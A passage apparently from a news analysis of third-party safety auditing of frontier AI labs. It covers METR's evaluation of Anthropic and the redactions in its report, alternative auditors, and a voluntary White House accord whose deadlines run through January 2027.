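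These complaints suggest opposite biases. Ties to a company might lead an evaluator to play down a risk, and ties to a movement that fears AI might lead it to exaggerate one. METR's record fits neither very well, since it has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low while criticising the arguments for that conclusion. But a sceptic can't tell whether METR is biased from a report in which Anthropic has redacted most of the best evidence, so the redactions harm METR's credibility as well as the public's understanding.

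The alternatives have drawbacks too. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review one another's models, which would require competitors to give each other access to their systems. Contractors such as Booz Allen already test AI for clients and are not known for alarmism, but they may want those clients' business. Government testers would also be subject to political pressure. Staff at the American testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

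The White House has preferred to let the industry police itself. "These people are not 12-year-olds," an official told Curi. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed a voluntary accord that included a promise to use outside auditors or evaluators, but gave no date. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the government published dates on 3 December, after the companies met with its AI task force.

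| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to track how safe its models are |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say which technical safety controls it plans, and by when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check that the company is complying |

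Under this timetable, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to check, and it will write those standards itself. The pledges remain voluntary, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and Stan lists no penalty for missing a date.

Auditors may also be hard to find. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks to answer one question about one company. Doing the same for all six companies every three months would occupy about 13 people, roughly half of the 25 technical staff that METR lists. A company short of time could more easily hire a large consultancy, which would meet the deadline even if its staff had never tested a frontier model.
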